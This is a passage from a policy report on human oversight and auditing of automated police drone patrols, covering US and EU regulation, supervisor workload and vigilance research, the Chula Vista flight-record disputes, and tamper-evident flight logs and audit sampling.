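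In early December 2026, a White House office was still reviewing the final rule. The review had begun on 10 July, and the FAA had until 7 December to issue the rule, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The roles could still change, but when the FAA reopened the proposal for comment in January, it asked only about right of way and devices that make aircraft electronically visible (FAA, 2026, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*).

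Public safety flights would come under a category called "civic interest". Pilot Institute's summary gives a limit of 25 drones for a civic-interest permit, requires a government contract and adds that the permit is not meant to replace the waivers that public agencies already use. Forces with Part 91 waivers would therefore probably keep them, along with their remote pilots. Forces that rely on Part 107 waivers are in a weaker position. Day, in *What FAA Part 108 Could Mean for Public Safety Drone Operations*, warns that the draft would end those waivers and force established programmes such as Fort Wayne's to start again under the new rule. (Day also expects pilots to need a new Part 108 rating, which contradicts the FAA's fact sheet.)

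### Police flights in Europe

The European Union's common civil aviation safety rules exclude aircraft while they do police, customs, border-control, search-and-rescue or similar work for a public authority (Regulation 2018/1139, Article 2). Member states must still have due regard to the regulation's safety aims, and may choose to apply the common rules to these flights. France instead uses its own regulation of 2023.

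No common European aviation rule therefore sets the training a police drone supervisor needs or the number of drones they may watch. The exclusion covers only flight safety, so other EU law can still apply to the drone's software. The most important example is the AI Act, which has an article on human oversight.

### Approving, stopping and reviewing

When a police force promises "human oversight" of a patrol, it may mean that an officer approves each action, that an officer watches and can stop the drone, or that somebody reviews the flight later. An officer needs different things for each kind of oversight.

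| | Approving each action | Watching with power to stop | Reviewing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | What the drone proposes, why, and what the order allows | Live position, video and the drone's next move | The order, the route, the footage and every command |
| Time | The drone can wait safely for an answer. | The officer can notice and act before the harm is done. | The reviewer starts before anyone deletes the footage. |
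| Competence | The officer knows the order well enough to refuse. | The officer can recognise trouble without a prompt. | The reviewer understands flight data and did not run the patrol. |
| Control | The drone does nothing until the officer agrees. | A stop command reaches the drone and works. | The reviewer can change or end later patrols. |

Approval works best for rare decisions that can wait. For example, the search drones of Cleland-Huang and colleagues need a person's approval before they switch search strategies. If a drone asks for approval forty times a night, the officer will probably start to click "yes" without reading. The software also needs a safe default for when nobody responds. In the flooded district, a drone that gets no response should continue its normal patrol and not follow anyone.

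The supervisor's power to stop the drone is useful only if there is time to use it. Suppose the drone is 100 m from the cordon and heading out towards it at 12 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 18 m. The remaining 82 m gives the supervisor just under seven seconds to notice the problem, decide and press the button, and for the command to arrive. If the drone is only 35 m from the cordon, there are 1.4 seconds for all of this.

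In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about two and 26 seconds. In 26 seconds, a drone at 12 m/s covers more than 300 m, which is half the length of the district. A supervisor who only has to press a button may be quicker than a driver, who has to get their hands and feet back into position, but it would be unwise to rely on a person to stop the drone at the boundary. The geofence should keep the drone inside the district, while the supervisor makes decisions that unfold over minutes, such as whether to keep the camera on someone.

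Someone who reviews the recording after a flight can replay a doubtful minute ten times, although by then it is too late to stop a breach. A supervisor who watches forty hours of mostly empty streets can't give each minute that much attention.

### How many drones one person can handle

Researchers estimate the number of drones that one person can control with a measure called fan-out. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on an interface for supervising drone fleets, describes it as a calculation from how long a drone stays active and how long each interaction with it takes. A common version uses the neglect time, NT, for which a drone can safely be left alone, and the interaction time, IT, that each intervention takes:

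fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

If a drone can be left alone for 4 minutes and each intervention takes 1 minute, one supervisor can handle 4/1 + 1 = 5 drones. The supervisor spends a minute on one drone, then a minute on each of the other four, and returns to the first just as its four minutes run out.

This rota leaves the supervisor no spare time, and it works only if the drones need help one at a time. Suppose drone 2 reports an obstacle it can't get round just as drone 4 films a person struggling in the water. If the supervisor helps drone 2 first, the person in the water waits a minute. If the supervisor responds to drone 4 first, drone 2 hovers and drains its battery. Drone 2's delay could be worse without automatic safeguards, because a drone that keeps flying at 12 m/s covers 720 m in a minute, which is more than the length of the district.

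Simultaneous alerts are common even with fewer drones. A standard queueing model gives the results below if each drone needs help at random moments, on average 4 minutes after its last intervention, and interventions vary in length but average 1 minute.

| Drones in flight | Alerts that arrive while the supervisor is busy | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 12 seconds |
| 3 | 38% | 28 seconds |
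| 4 | 55% | 48 seconds |
| 5 | 69% | 75 seconds |

According to the formula, one person can manage five drones, but at that number more than two-thirds of the alerts have to wait. Police should therefore first decide how long an alert may wait, since even 28 seconds could be too long if somebody may be drowning, and then work out the number of drones.

The model also assumes that problems with one drone are independent of problems with another. This is optimistic, because a gust, a mobile network failure or an approaching helicopter can affect every drone at once.

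A drone also has to wait while a supervisor who has just turned to it works out where it is, which way its camera faces and what it was doing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, included these delays in a simulation, and the predicted number of drones per person fell by up to 67%, mainly because of lost awareness of the situation. Even when the automation did nearly everything and people handled only the exceptions, the number fell by 36%. In the example of five drones, a 36% reduction would leave about three and a 67% reduction fewer than two.

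### What people miss

Interface design can make the problem worse. According to *FleetScape*, many systems spread information across separate camera feeds, panels of readings and flat maps, and supervisors have to combine them in their heads. They must also mentally rotate each view to match the direction the drone is pointing. An officer watching four feeds may see a person climb over a wall and still not know which side of the cordon the wall is on.

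Flying vehicles seem to be harder to supervise than ground vehicles. In an experiment reported in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people monitored both kinds under hazardous conditions. They understood the situation less well and had a higher workload with aircraft. Their awareness was better when they could feel the warnings, with or without a visual warning, than when the warnings were only visual, and their workload was no higher. A police command centre could try this cheaply, for instance with a wristband that vibrates when the drone nears the cordon.

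*GURU* (2026) cites field studies from a US military research programme in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. The supervisor's measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. *GURU* concludes that people should set goals and limits and deal with exceptions, while the aircraft handle anything urgent. This arrangement suits police surveillance less well than a swarm's search of an empty building, because the exceptions in police work include people in their gardens, and software may not flag them.

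People's own estimates are a poor guide to how many drones they can manage. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), volunteers ran simulated search-and-rescue missions with and without software that suggested what to do next. On average, they believed they could manage 7.54 drones with the software and 6.83 without it. These figures measure confidence, so a police force that set its staffing by such estimates could end up with supervisors who feel comfortable but miss things.

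A patrol of an evacuated district is more likely to bore the supervisor than to overload them. Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes a test in which people watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and were asked to report occasional double steps. They missed about 16% in the first half-hour, about 26% in the second, and slightly more after that. Most of the decline came within the first hour, so a two-hour shift is too long for this kind of watching.

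Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) ran a test much closer to drone supervision in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. Participants oversaw several simulated vehicles for four hours but had to act only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and they were distracted almost half the time. Yet the person with the second-best score, only 1% below the best, was distracted for nearly a third of the session but looked back at the screen at regular intervals. This strategy worked because the system alerted people when they had to act. It would probably fail for a problem that triggers no alert, such as a camera that has drifted towards a bedroom window.

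Automated alerts help a tired supervisor, but people come to depend on them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task with several gauges to monitor. Some also had a computer aid that flagged important events. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65% of cases. These figures cover only moments when the aid was wrong, so they don't show that people do better overall without one, but a police force employs a supervisor to catch exactly those errors.

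The older experiments used simple tasks and mostly volunteers, so a trained officer with a modern display may do better. Software has also improved since 1999, but this may make supervisors worse at catching its failures, because they get less practice at noticing them when an alert system rarely fails.

Proposed Part 108 would allow shifts far longer than these results support. According to Pilot Institute, staff could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with 10 hours' rest in every 24. The patrol in the flooded district runs from 20:00 to 06:00 for three nights, a total of 30 hours, so one flight coordinator could legally watch all of it. Two officers who swapped every half-hour would each take ten turns a night, which is much closer to what people can sustain.

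### The case for fewer operators

Drone companies are instead moving towards having one pilot supervise several drones. Writing for the manufacturer Skydio, Player and Stoltz (2026) argue in *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* that staffing is the main obstacle to expanding a drone programme. In September 2025 the FAA allowed one Las Vegas police pilot to oversee up to four Skydio drones at once. The New York Power Authority got a similar approval in January 2026, and twelve more agencies, including the police in New York and San Francisco, followed in March. Player and Stoltz describe one pilot starting four pre-programmed security patrols at the same time and supervising them.

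Automation is meant to reduce the supervisor's workload. The drones find their own routes and handle a low battery or a lost link without help. The supervisor sees all the aircraft on one screen and can pause them, lower them or bring them home with a single click. This fleet-wide command works well when a helicopter approaches, because all the drones need the same response. But if two cameras find two people at once, the supervisor still has to look at them one after the other.

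Being able to fly two drones at once is also an advantage in the flooded district. When the first drone runs low on battery, the supervisor can send a second to replace it before the first leaves, so the watch has no gap. Under a one-to-one waiver, American police would need a second pilot for those few minutes. Two drones doing one job in one place would be much easier to follow than four patrols in four districts.

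Under the ordinary waiver, which limits how many drones a pilot flies at once, one pilot can look after several docks if only one drone is in the air. This weakens the economic argument in DroneXL (2026) that multi-drone approval frees police from needing a pilot for every dock. Las Vegas police, with 13 rooftop docks, made over 10,000 flights in 2025, or about 27 a day, which is roughly two per dock if spread evenly. Multi-drone approval matters when calls overlap or when the force wants several patrols in the air together, which is also when the pilot is busiest.

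Sunflower Labs, which sells security drones, has a waiver for one pilot to fly six at once. Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver* reports that this can support at least 18 installed systems per pilot, assuming that each drone flies eight hours a day. Eighteen drones would then fly 144 hours a day, the same as six drones flying around the clock. The pilot's post would therefore have to be staffed 24 hours a day, which takes at least three people a day, and the flights would have to be spaced almost perfectly so that no more than six drones are in the air at once.

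It is not entirely clear how strictly the FAA examines these plans. Skydio refers to a streamlined process. Zoldi's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* reports that an FAA official told a conference in March 2026 that the agency still reviewed public safety cases individually, typically with a limit of around four drones per pilot. Applicants must show that going from one drone to three does not increase the risk of a mid-air collision or an injury on the ground, and that the pilot remains aware of the situation. DroneXL (2026) also described the review as case by case in August.

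Nobody published the conditions of the waivers when the twelve agencies got their approvals, so outsiders can't tell what evidence about workload convinced the FAA. That evidence may be adequate on collision risk, since low-flying drones rarely meet other aircraft and the software checks for those that broadcast their position. But the FAA does not ask whether a pilot with four screens would notice that one camera was filming outside the authorised limits. A city that wants to know will have to run its own tests.

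### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) addresses supervision more directly. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The supervisor must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
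- interpret that output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it;
- stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Stopping a drone safely takes some planning because hovering or landing can itself be dangerous. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An officer with only a morning's training who needs a commander's permission to end a patrol would be unlikely to meet that standard.

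Article 14 has a stricter rule for software that identifies people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers who consider two checks disproportionate can waive this requirement for police.

All these duties apply only to high-risk systems. The Act defines those by function, so the classification applies to each of the drone's functions rather than to the drone as a whole.

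| Function of a police drone | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Matching faces against a watchlist | Yes, where the law allows it at all. The Act bans police from doing this live in public places, with narrow exceptions. |
| Detecting people in border control | Yes |
| Estimating whether a particular person will commit a crime | Yes. The Act bans it outright if the estimate rests only on profiling or personality traits. |
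| Marking a warm body in the flooded district | Probably not, if the software neither identifies nor profiles anyone |
| Choosing streets to patrol from crime records | Probably not, if the software does not profile individuals |
| Autopilot and geofence | Not under the list of police uses. The Act leaves the safety of drones mainly to aviation law. |

The same thermal detector could therefore be high-risk on a border patrol but fall outside Article 14 over a flooded street, although both supervisors have the same job and the same weaknesses. The patrol planner is a more serious omission. It can determine which neighbourhood police watch every night for years, yet it seems to fall outside the high-risk list as long as it ranks places and not people. For the autopilot, the Act relies on aviation law, but the common European rules in that law do not cover police flights.

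The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and these duties were originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under the 2024 text, systems that public authorities already use have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly. A force that buys a border drone now should put Article 14's requirements in the contract, because a proper stop control or a better display may be hard to add later.

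### Oversight that only reassures

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, argues that rules like Article 14 can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 such policies with research on how people work with algorithms. He found that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. They rely too much on the software, and when they override it, they often make its decisions worse.

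His second objection is political. Once a law requires a human supervisor, officials can defend a doubtful system by pointing to that person. This gives the public a false sense of security and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility when something goes wrong, because the supervisor may be blamed instead. With drone patrols, for example, police could truthfully reassure a council that an officer monitors every flight, even if that officer is watching four screens and has been awake for nine hours.

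Green wants the agency to justify using the algorithm in the first place, and to show with evidence that its supervisors can do their job. The public or its representatives would review that justification before the agency could go ahead. He does not want the software to run without human supervisors.

One reply from defenders of oversight duties is that Article 14 requires more than a supervisor's presence. The system must be designed to make oversight effective, so a supervisor's inability to follow what the drone is doing would be evidence of a breach by the manufacturer. Sterz and colleagues (2024) try to make that standard more precise in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, arguing that an effective supervisor needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, control over their own attention and behaviour, and the right intentions. The vigilance experiments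 suggest that control over attention and behaviour is the hardest of these conditions to meet during a night shift.

Laux (2023) takes Green's criticism as a reason to build better institutions around the supervisor. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, he assumes that supervisors may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. His remedies include collective decisions, limited terms of office and a duty to give reasons. Some of these would be easy to adopt for a patrol. For example, police could rotate supervisors between units and, when there is time, have two officers decide whether to follow someone.

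Supervisors can also catch some problems that the programmers didn't anticipate. A supervisor can recognise the resident who has come back for her medicine, or call off a patrol when the reasons for the order no longer apply. This is a good reason to keep a supervisor, but it doesn't show how many problems supervisors catch, so the evidence Green demands is still needed.

Police could produce that evidence with staged tests. On random nights, someone would stage a problem during the patrol, such as an actor crossing the cordon, a camera turning slowly towards the occupied homes or a false battery reading, and record whether the supervisor noticed and how long it took. Even if supervisors catch all 20 staged problems, their true miss rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Catching 100 out of 100 would lower that limit to 3%. The force should run the tests with the same number of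 drones and the same shift lengths as real patrols, and someone outside the drone unit should choose the nights, because supervisors who expect a test will watch more closely.

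## What flight records can prove

Flight records may show that a drone's camera drifted towards occupied homes even if the supervisor didn't notice, provided that the drone stored the right data and nobody has changed them since. Police often publish maps of their drone flights as evidence that they keep to the rules, but a map covers only part of what a prefect or city council authorises.

### The records a check needs

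A complete compliance check on the flooded district needs seven records, and no single organisation is likely to hold them all.

| Record | Who usually holds it | Breach that stays hidden without it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The prefect and the police | The drone flew outside the permitted hours, area or purpose. |
| Plan, with the software version and settings | The police, or the vendor if the planner runs on its servers | Somebody raised the priority of sector A without the commander's approval. |
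| Flown track | The drone, then the police or the vendor's cloud service | The drone crossed the cordon or entered the no-fly area. |
| Camera direction and zoom | The drone | The drone stayed inside the cordon but filmed bedrooms outside it. |
| Alerts | The ground software | The supervisor dismissed a boundary warning, or somebody switched on a detector that the order doesn't cover. |
| Human interventions | The ground software | An officer took over the controls to watch one person, and the detour looks like automatic replanning. |
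| Access to footage | The video storage system, which a vendor may run | An officer searched or copied the footage weeks later for another purpose. |

The software version matters because an update on the second night can change the route even if every setting stays the same. The clocks matter too, because if the drone's and the command centre's differ by a minute, a checker may look for the drone 720 m from where it was.

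According to Karp, private companies often manage the data that police drones collect, although the police-technology company Axon says that police own and control their data. The contract should let the checker fetch records directly from the vendor. Otherwise the drone unit chooses what to export, and the checker can't tell whether anything is missing.

### What a track leaves out

Suppose the drone hovers 150 m from a row of houses. With a 60-degree field of view, the picture is about 173 m wide and takes in the whole row. At 3 degrees, it is about 8 m wide, roughly enough to frame one front door. The flight track is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the viewing was lawful.

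Purpose is harder still to prove, because no sensor can measure an officer's reason for flying. The log may have a field for the reason, but an officer who wants to hide a breach will enter a false one. The checker needs evidence that the drone unit didn't write, such as the emergency call log, and should also look at what happened to the footage. If the log lists "theft patrol" but an officer later searches the video for one resident, the search is better evidence of purpose than the log entry.

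### Ten thousand flights over Chula Vista

Chula Vista provides the best-documented test of what outsiders can learn from police flight records. The city's police force bans the use of drones for general surveillance and patrol, and it publishes the date, time, location and path of each flight with a summary of the call. In 2024 the technology magazine WIRED used such data to check whether the drones flew only to emergency calls or for lawful searches.

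Reason's *Police Flew Drones Over One California City Nearly 20,000 Times* reports that WIRED analysed nearly 10,000 flights from July 2021 to September 2023, using more than 22.3 million coordinates. WIRED's reporters compared the flights with emergency calls and counted the residents under each path. They could link most flights to a call. About 10% had no stated purpose and matched no relevant call, and police listed the reason for 498 flights as an "unknown problem". Nearly 400 flights never came within half a mile of the location of any call from the preceding half-hour.

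The average flight passed over 13 census blocks, with about 4,700 residents. Drones spent ten times longer above a typical block on the poorer west side than above one in the east. Police attributed the difference to the number of emergency calls from each area, and WIRED's analysis confirmed that calls explained most of it. Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024) reports the force's broader defence that the flights save lives and spare people unnecessary encounters with officers.

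The unmatched flights don't prove that police were patrolling. Pilots in Chula Vista listen to emergency calls live and can launch before a dispatcher has finished taking the details, so the paperwork may be completed after the drone takes off. The Chula Vista Police Department's *Drone Program* page warns that its two public databases are separate, rely partly on manual data entry and sometimes differ from the actual flight data. The 10% amounts to roughly a thousand flights, and some of the mismatches are probably clerical errors. But the same weakness in the records prevents the police from using them to show that all of those flights were lawful.

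In the records request *CVPD* (2023), Mehrotra also asked the force for complaints that mentioned drones, internal investigations into misuse and a guide to its flight databases. The city postponed its answer five times in under three months.

The public data can't show how police use the camera either. A police spokesman told the San Diego Union-Tribune in 2026 that pilots may point the camera down only when directly over a call, according to UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program*. The rule is sensible, and the force could show that pilots follow it by publishing the camera's angle beside each flight path. Without the angle, residents would need to see the video to check.

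### The court case over the video

In April 2021 Arturo Castañares, who publishes the newspaper La Prensa San Diego, asked for all the drone video from the previous month, except footage from pending investigations. He wanted to "independently verify" the assurance that police weren't spying on residents, The Marshall Project (2023) reported. The city eventually gave him flight data, call logs and reports on each flight, but no video. It argued that every flight to an emergency call was an investigation, and California law exempts investigative records from disclosure.

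The city also said that redacting the videos would take too much work. Its drones had recorded 537 videos in March 2021, lasting almost 92 hours, from about 370 calls. A technician needed about 20 hours to blur faces, number plates and gardens in one hour of video, so the whole month would take 229 working days. A trial judge agreed with the city in 2023.

In December 2023, the California Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in *Arturo Castañares v. The Superior Court of San Diego County*. The court divided the footage by the reason for each flight. Police may withhold video that is part of an investigation file, and video of a suspected offence even if they never opened a file. Video of a purely factual inquiry, such as a mountain lion in the street or a stranded driver, isn't an investigative record. The city could still argue that privacy or cost outweighed the public interest in releasing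 it. The state's Supreme Court declined to review the decision on 10 April 2024, according to the law firm Best Best & Krieger.

The trial judge then ordered the city to list the videos and explain each one. According to La Prensa San Diego's *CV Submits "Unsatisfactory" Document in Drone Lawsuit*, some entries had no date or time, and several gave the same description of a brush fire for unrelated calls. The judge rejected the list. Two city lawyers apologised but couldn't explain the errors. The city made these mistakes in a document for a judge, so auditors shouldn't rely on summaries that staff write after the flights.

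The corrected list had 356 videos. The city put 298 in investigation files, 51 under suspected offences and seven under factual inquiries, according to La Prensa San Diego's *LPSD Publisher Wins Lawsuit Over Police Drone Videos* (2025). Castañares asked the judge to release all seven factual inquiries and 30 of the videos listed under suspected offences. The judge watched those 37 videos and in May 2025 ordered the city to release 25 of them, some with faces and addresses blurred. (The City of Chula Vista's *Statement on the Matter of Arturo Castañares v. the City* (2025) puts the number at about 24.)

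The city appealed again, and on 14 August 2025 the Supreme Court turned it down for the second time, which ended the dispute over the videos. In October a judge ordered the city to pay $499,114 for Castañares's legal costs (DroneXL, 2025). La Prensa San Diego's *CV Ordered to Pay $500K to LPSD Lawyers in Drone Case* describes two of the released videos. In one, the drone looks for a burning car, and in the other, it looks for a Jeep that had left the road. It finds neither. The case settled who may see such footage but didn't show that police had misused the drones.

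Police might find it harder to withhold drone footage as investigative records when it comes from scheduled patrols rather than emergency calls. California's Supreme Court had already held that bulk scans from automatic number-plate readers were not investigative records. The appeal judges distinguished drone video from those scans because an officer decides to send each drone to a particular call. A scheduled patrol has no call behind it, so its routine footage looks more like bulk scanning. Privacy would still be a strong argument against releasing that footage to everyone.

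The 229 days were for preparing the video for publication. An official auditor with the legal power to see the originals wouldn't need them blurred, and could watch all 92 hours at normal speed in under 12 working days.

### Making a log hard to change

A checker also needs to know that nobody has edited the flight records. One protection is a digital signature, which the drone computes from a record using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the record was signed with the secret key and hasn't changed since. But if police keep the secret key on an office computer, they can alter the record and sign it again.

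Chained hashes make selective editing harder. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and it changes completely if one character of the data changes. Each entry in the log gets a fingerprint computed from the entry itself, r, and the previous fingerprint:

h_n = H(h_(n−1), r_n).

If somebody edits the entry for 02:10 to hide a detour, its fingerprint and all later ones change. A person who controls the whole log could still recompute the entire chain. To make this detectable, the drone could send its latest fingerprint every few minutes to an outside body, such as the data protection authority. Police could then no longer rewrite the earlier part of the flight without creating a mismatch with the fingerprints held there. With a common method, each fingerprint takes up 32 bytes and reveals nothing about the video.

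Trusted hardware, a separate, secure part of the drone's processor, stores the signing key and signs data without letting other software read the key. It can also sign a statement of which software the drone is running. The delivery-drone system of Beck and colleagues uses this statement to show a property owner that nobody has altered the drone's privacy controls. In 2020 commercial drones didn't yet have such hardware. In the prototype, the statement covered the computer that ran the drone's applications but not the separate board that flew the aircraft.

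These methods can show that a record hasn't been changed, but not that it was true to begin with. A signature on Chula Vista's hand-typed data would preserve the typing errors. A signature also can't reveal a flight that nobody logged. To detect missing flights, the drone should number its flights in sequence, and a checker should compare the count with the dock's own record of door openings and battery charges.

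Minnesota's seven-day limit on keeping drone footage protects people who happen to walk under a drone, but after a week the auditor has a digital fingerprint of the footage and nothing to compare it with. The auditor should therefore choose which flights to review within the week and take custody of that footage before police delete the rest.

### India's "no permission, no take-off"

India designed a national system that ties a signed permission to a signed log. The DGCA's *Civil Aviation Requirements* (2018), from the country's aviation regulator, made compliance with it a manufacturing standard for all but the smallest drones, along with geofencing and a flight controller that logs data. The process was meant to work like this:

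1. The operator registers the drone, its owner and its pilot once on a government platform called Digital Sky.
2. Before each flight, the operator marks the intended area on a map. International Airport Review describes an app that approves or refuses the request instantly.
3. The server checks whether the area overlaps a prohibited zone or breaks a height limit, for example near an airport.
4. If the request passes, the regulator signs a digital permission and sends it to the drone.
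5. The drone checks the signature and won't take off without a valid permission.
6. The drone logs the flight and signs the log with its own key. The operator uploads the log, and software compares it with the permission.

In 2021, certification testers had a procedure for checking a drone's flight log against its permissions. They loaded a set of permissions onto the drone, retrieved its log and uploaded it to a portal, which produced a compliance report.

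How far a flight log can be trusted depends on where the drone stores its key. According to Beck and colleagues, India's basic certification level let manufacturers store the key in ordinary software, where malicious code might copy it. The next level required them to store it in trusted hardware, which also had to check the flight permission.

The system never became the routine check on flights that its designers intended. India's Drone Rules of 2021 require prior permission only in "red" and "yellow" zones. The government gained the power to make the take-off lock compulsory later, but Mondaq reported that the lock would not come into force immediately, and National Law Review found no mandatory safety features in force at the time. The Ministry of Civil Aviation's draft *Civil Drone (Promotion and Regulation) Bill, 2025* would ban tampering with mandatory features but again leaves the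 government to specify them later. The design has therefore been tested far more on paper and in certification than in everyday flying, and it's hard to say how many bad flights it would stop.

Police drones seem to fall under the current rules. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates says the rules exempt the army, navy and air force, and Lexology's *Drone Regulation 2026* (2025) finds no specific distinction between public and private drones. The draft law would also exempt the central armed police forces, which answer to the national government. It would still apply to state agencies, so state police would probably remain covered.

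A French prefecture could use the design for the flooded district. It would sign a file specifying the cordon, the hours and the limit of two recording cameras, and the drone would not leave its dock without it. A person would still have to read the justification before signing.

### Proving where the drone was not

Signed positions can also prove that a drone stayed out of an area, even between readings. Security researchers call this a proof of alibi. Suppose trusted hardware signs the drone's position at A and again at B, t seconds later, and the drone's top speed is v. If the drone visited some point P in between, it must have flown from A to P and then from P to B, so

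AP + PB ≤ vt.

The points that satisfy this form an ellipse. If the ellipse doesn't touch the prohibited area, the drone can't have entered it.

For example, if the drone is 120 m from the edge of the helipad at both readings, it would have had to fly at least 240 m to visit the helipad between them. Allowing for a 5 m error in each position leaves 230 m. A drone with a top speed of 20 m/s can fly 200 m in 10 seconds and 300 m in 15, so readings 10 seconds apart prove that it stayed out, but readings 15 seconds apart don't. At 30 m from the edge, the readings must be less than 2.5 seconds apart. The drone can therefore sign its position less often when it is far from the boundary.

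The calculation has to use the drone's highest possible speed, including a tailwind, rather than its normal patrol speed of 12 m/s. The hardware signs whatever position the satellite receiver reports, so a false satellite signal can produce a validly signed record that puts the drone somewhere it wasn't. In principle, police could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince a checker that the drone stayed out of a forbidden area without revealing the rest of its route, which may suit forces that don't want to publish their patrol patterns.

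### What Remote ID adds

Anyone near a drone may be able to collect a separate record of its flight from Remote ID, a radio message that works rather like a number plate. Under the US rule, a drone with standard Remote ID broadcasts this message about once a second. It contains the drone's serial number or a temporary identifier, its position, height and speed, the time, the position of its control station and whether the drone has an emergency. An ordinary phone nearby can often receive it.

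A receiver on the hospital roof could pick up the patrol drone's broadcasts and record when it came near the helipad, without relying on police files. A gap in the receiver's log wouldn't prove that the drone stayed away, because buildings can block the signal. The US rule doesn't require the broadcasts to be digitally signed, so a cheap transmitter can imitate a drone that isn't there. The broadcasts also contain nothing about the camera, the flight's purpose or its authorisation.

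US police have no blanket exemption from Remote ID, but the FAA can authorise operators to fly without it. Europe's common identification rules come under an aviation law that excludes police flights, so each country decides what its police drones must broadcast. An exemption makes sense when a drone is watching an armed suspect who could use the signal to find the pilot. It would be much harder to justify for an announced patrol of a flooded district.

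*The Structural Shift Reshaping Commercial and Public Safety Drone Operations*, an article in the trade publication Commercial UAV News, predicts that the FAA will rely increasingly on Remote ID and other flight data in its enforcement, and advises operators to keep tamper-resistant logs. Such records may improve the evidence about airspace violations.

### How many flights to check

If a proportion p of flights break a rule, the chance that n randomly chosen flights include at least one of them is

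1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of flights contain a breach, a checker needs to review 299 flights for a 95% chance of finding at least one, because the chance of finding none is 0.99^299, or just under 0.05. If 5% contain a breach, 59 flights are enough. If each flight lasts 40 minutes and the checker watches it in full, the larger sample takes about 25 working days and the smaller one about five.

Above all, the calculation assumes that a checker can find the breach in the record. If only half of all breaches show up in the log and footage, a 1% breach rate looks like 0.5% to the checker, who then needs to review 598 flights. If police keep no record of camera direction or zoom and have deleted the video, the checker can't find out that an officer zoomed in on a bedroom, however many flights they review.

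The checker must also choose flights at random from a complete list. AH Datalytics' *About the data*, the notes for a site that collects published police flight logs, says that agencies decide which flights to publish and that it is unclear whether any agency reports everything. Some publish only the last 30 or 60 days. A random sample from such a list represents only the flights that police chose to publish. Breaches may cluster, for instance on one officer's shifts, so sampling each officer's flights separately would be sensible.

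The formula also assumes a very large number of flights. In a month of 370 flights, four of which break a rule, a sample of 195 gives the same 95% chance of including at least one of the four. The flooded district has only about fifteen flights a night, 45 in all, so sampling saves little time and somebody should check every flight.

For large programmes, software can check every flight for some breaches. It can compare the drone's track with the cordon and its flight times with the permitted hours, and use the camera's angle and zoom to work out which ground was in the picture. It can also rerun an in-flight monitor's rules on the stored log. Checking every flight finds rare breaches that a sample would probably miss, but it also produces false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 flights break a rule, and the software catches all of them but wrongly flags 2% of the others. Only about a third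 of the 298 flagged flights will be real breaches.

WIRED's comparison of flights with emergency calls was a check of this kind. It covered thousands of flights and identified those that needed explaining, but the public didn't have the records needed to explain them. Police could combine the two methods by having software check the time, place and camera angle of every flight, while an outside auditor watches the flagged footage and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is important because software can't recognise an unlawful purpose on a flight that otherwise looks normal.

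## Outside checks on police drone programmes

The auditor who watches this footage should come from outside the unit that flew the drone. In 2024 the Transit Bureau of the New York City Police Department (NYPD) had a team of one sergeant and four officers who used drones to spot young people riding on top of trains. The team decided when and where to fly, did the pre-flight checks and completed the paperwork. If the team had also judged whether its flights kept to the rules, it would have reviewed its own decisions using records it had written.

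Even an honest unit can miss violations when it reviews its own flights. If the officers patrolling the flooded district think that "people entering" includes anyone standing near the cordon, they will plan the patrol to film those people, then repeat the mistake in their review and pass the flights as compliant. Internal reviews are still worth having because pilots are well placed to notice a faulty geofence or an odd battery reading, but someone outside the unit should decide what the order allows.

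Four questions help to show whether an outside checker can do this job:

- Independence: does somebody outside the police appoint the checker and decide what the checker looks at?
- Access to records: can the checker get the orders, flight logs and footage without the drone unit choosing what to send?
- Technical skill: can the checker work out what the drone and its camera are able to do?
- Power: can the checker stop flights or force a change, or only recommend one?

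### New York's disclosure law

New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police to describe their surveillance tools publicly. At least 90 days before using a new tool, they must publish a draft "impact and use policy". Residents then have 45 days to comment, and the police commissioner must consider the comments and publish a final policy within another 45 days. The policy must cover ten subjects, including what the tool can do, who may use it, how long police keep the data and how they audit themselves. Police must add to the policy if they enhance the tool or find a new use for it.

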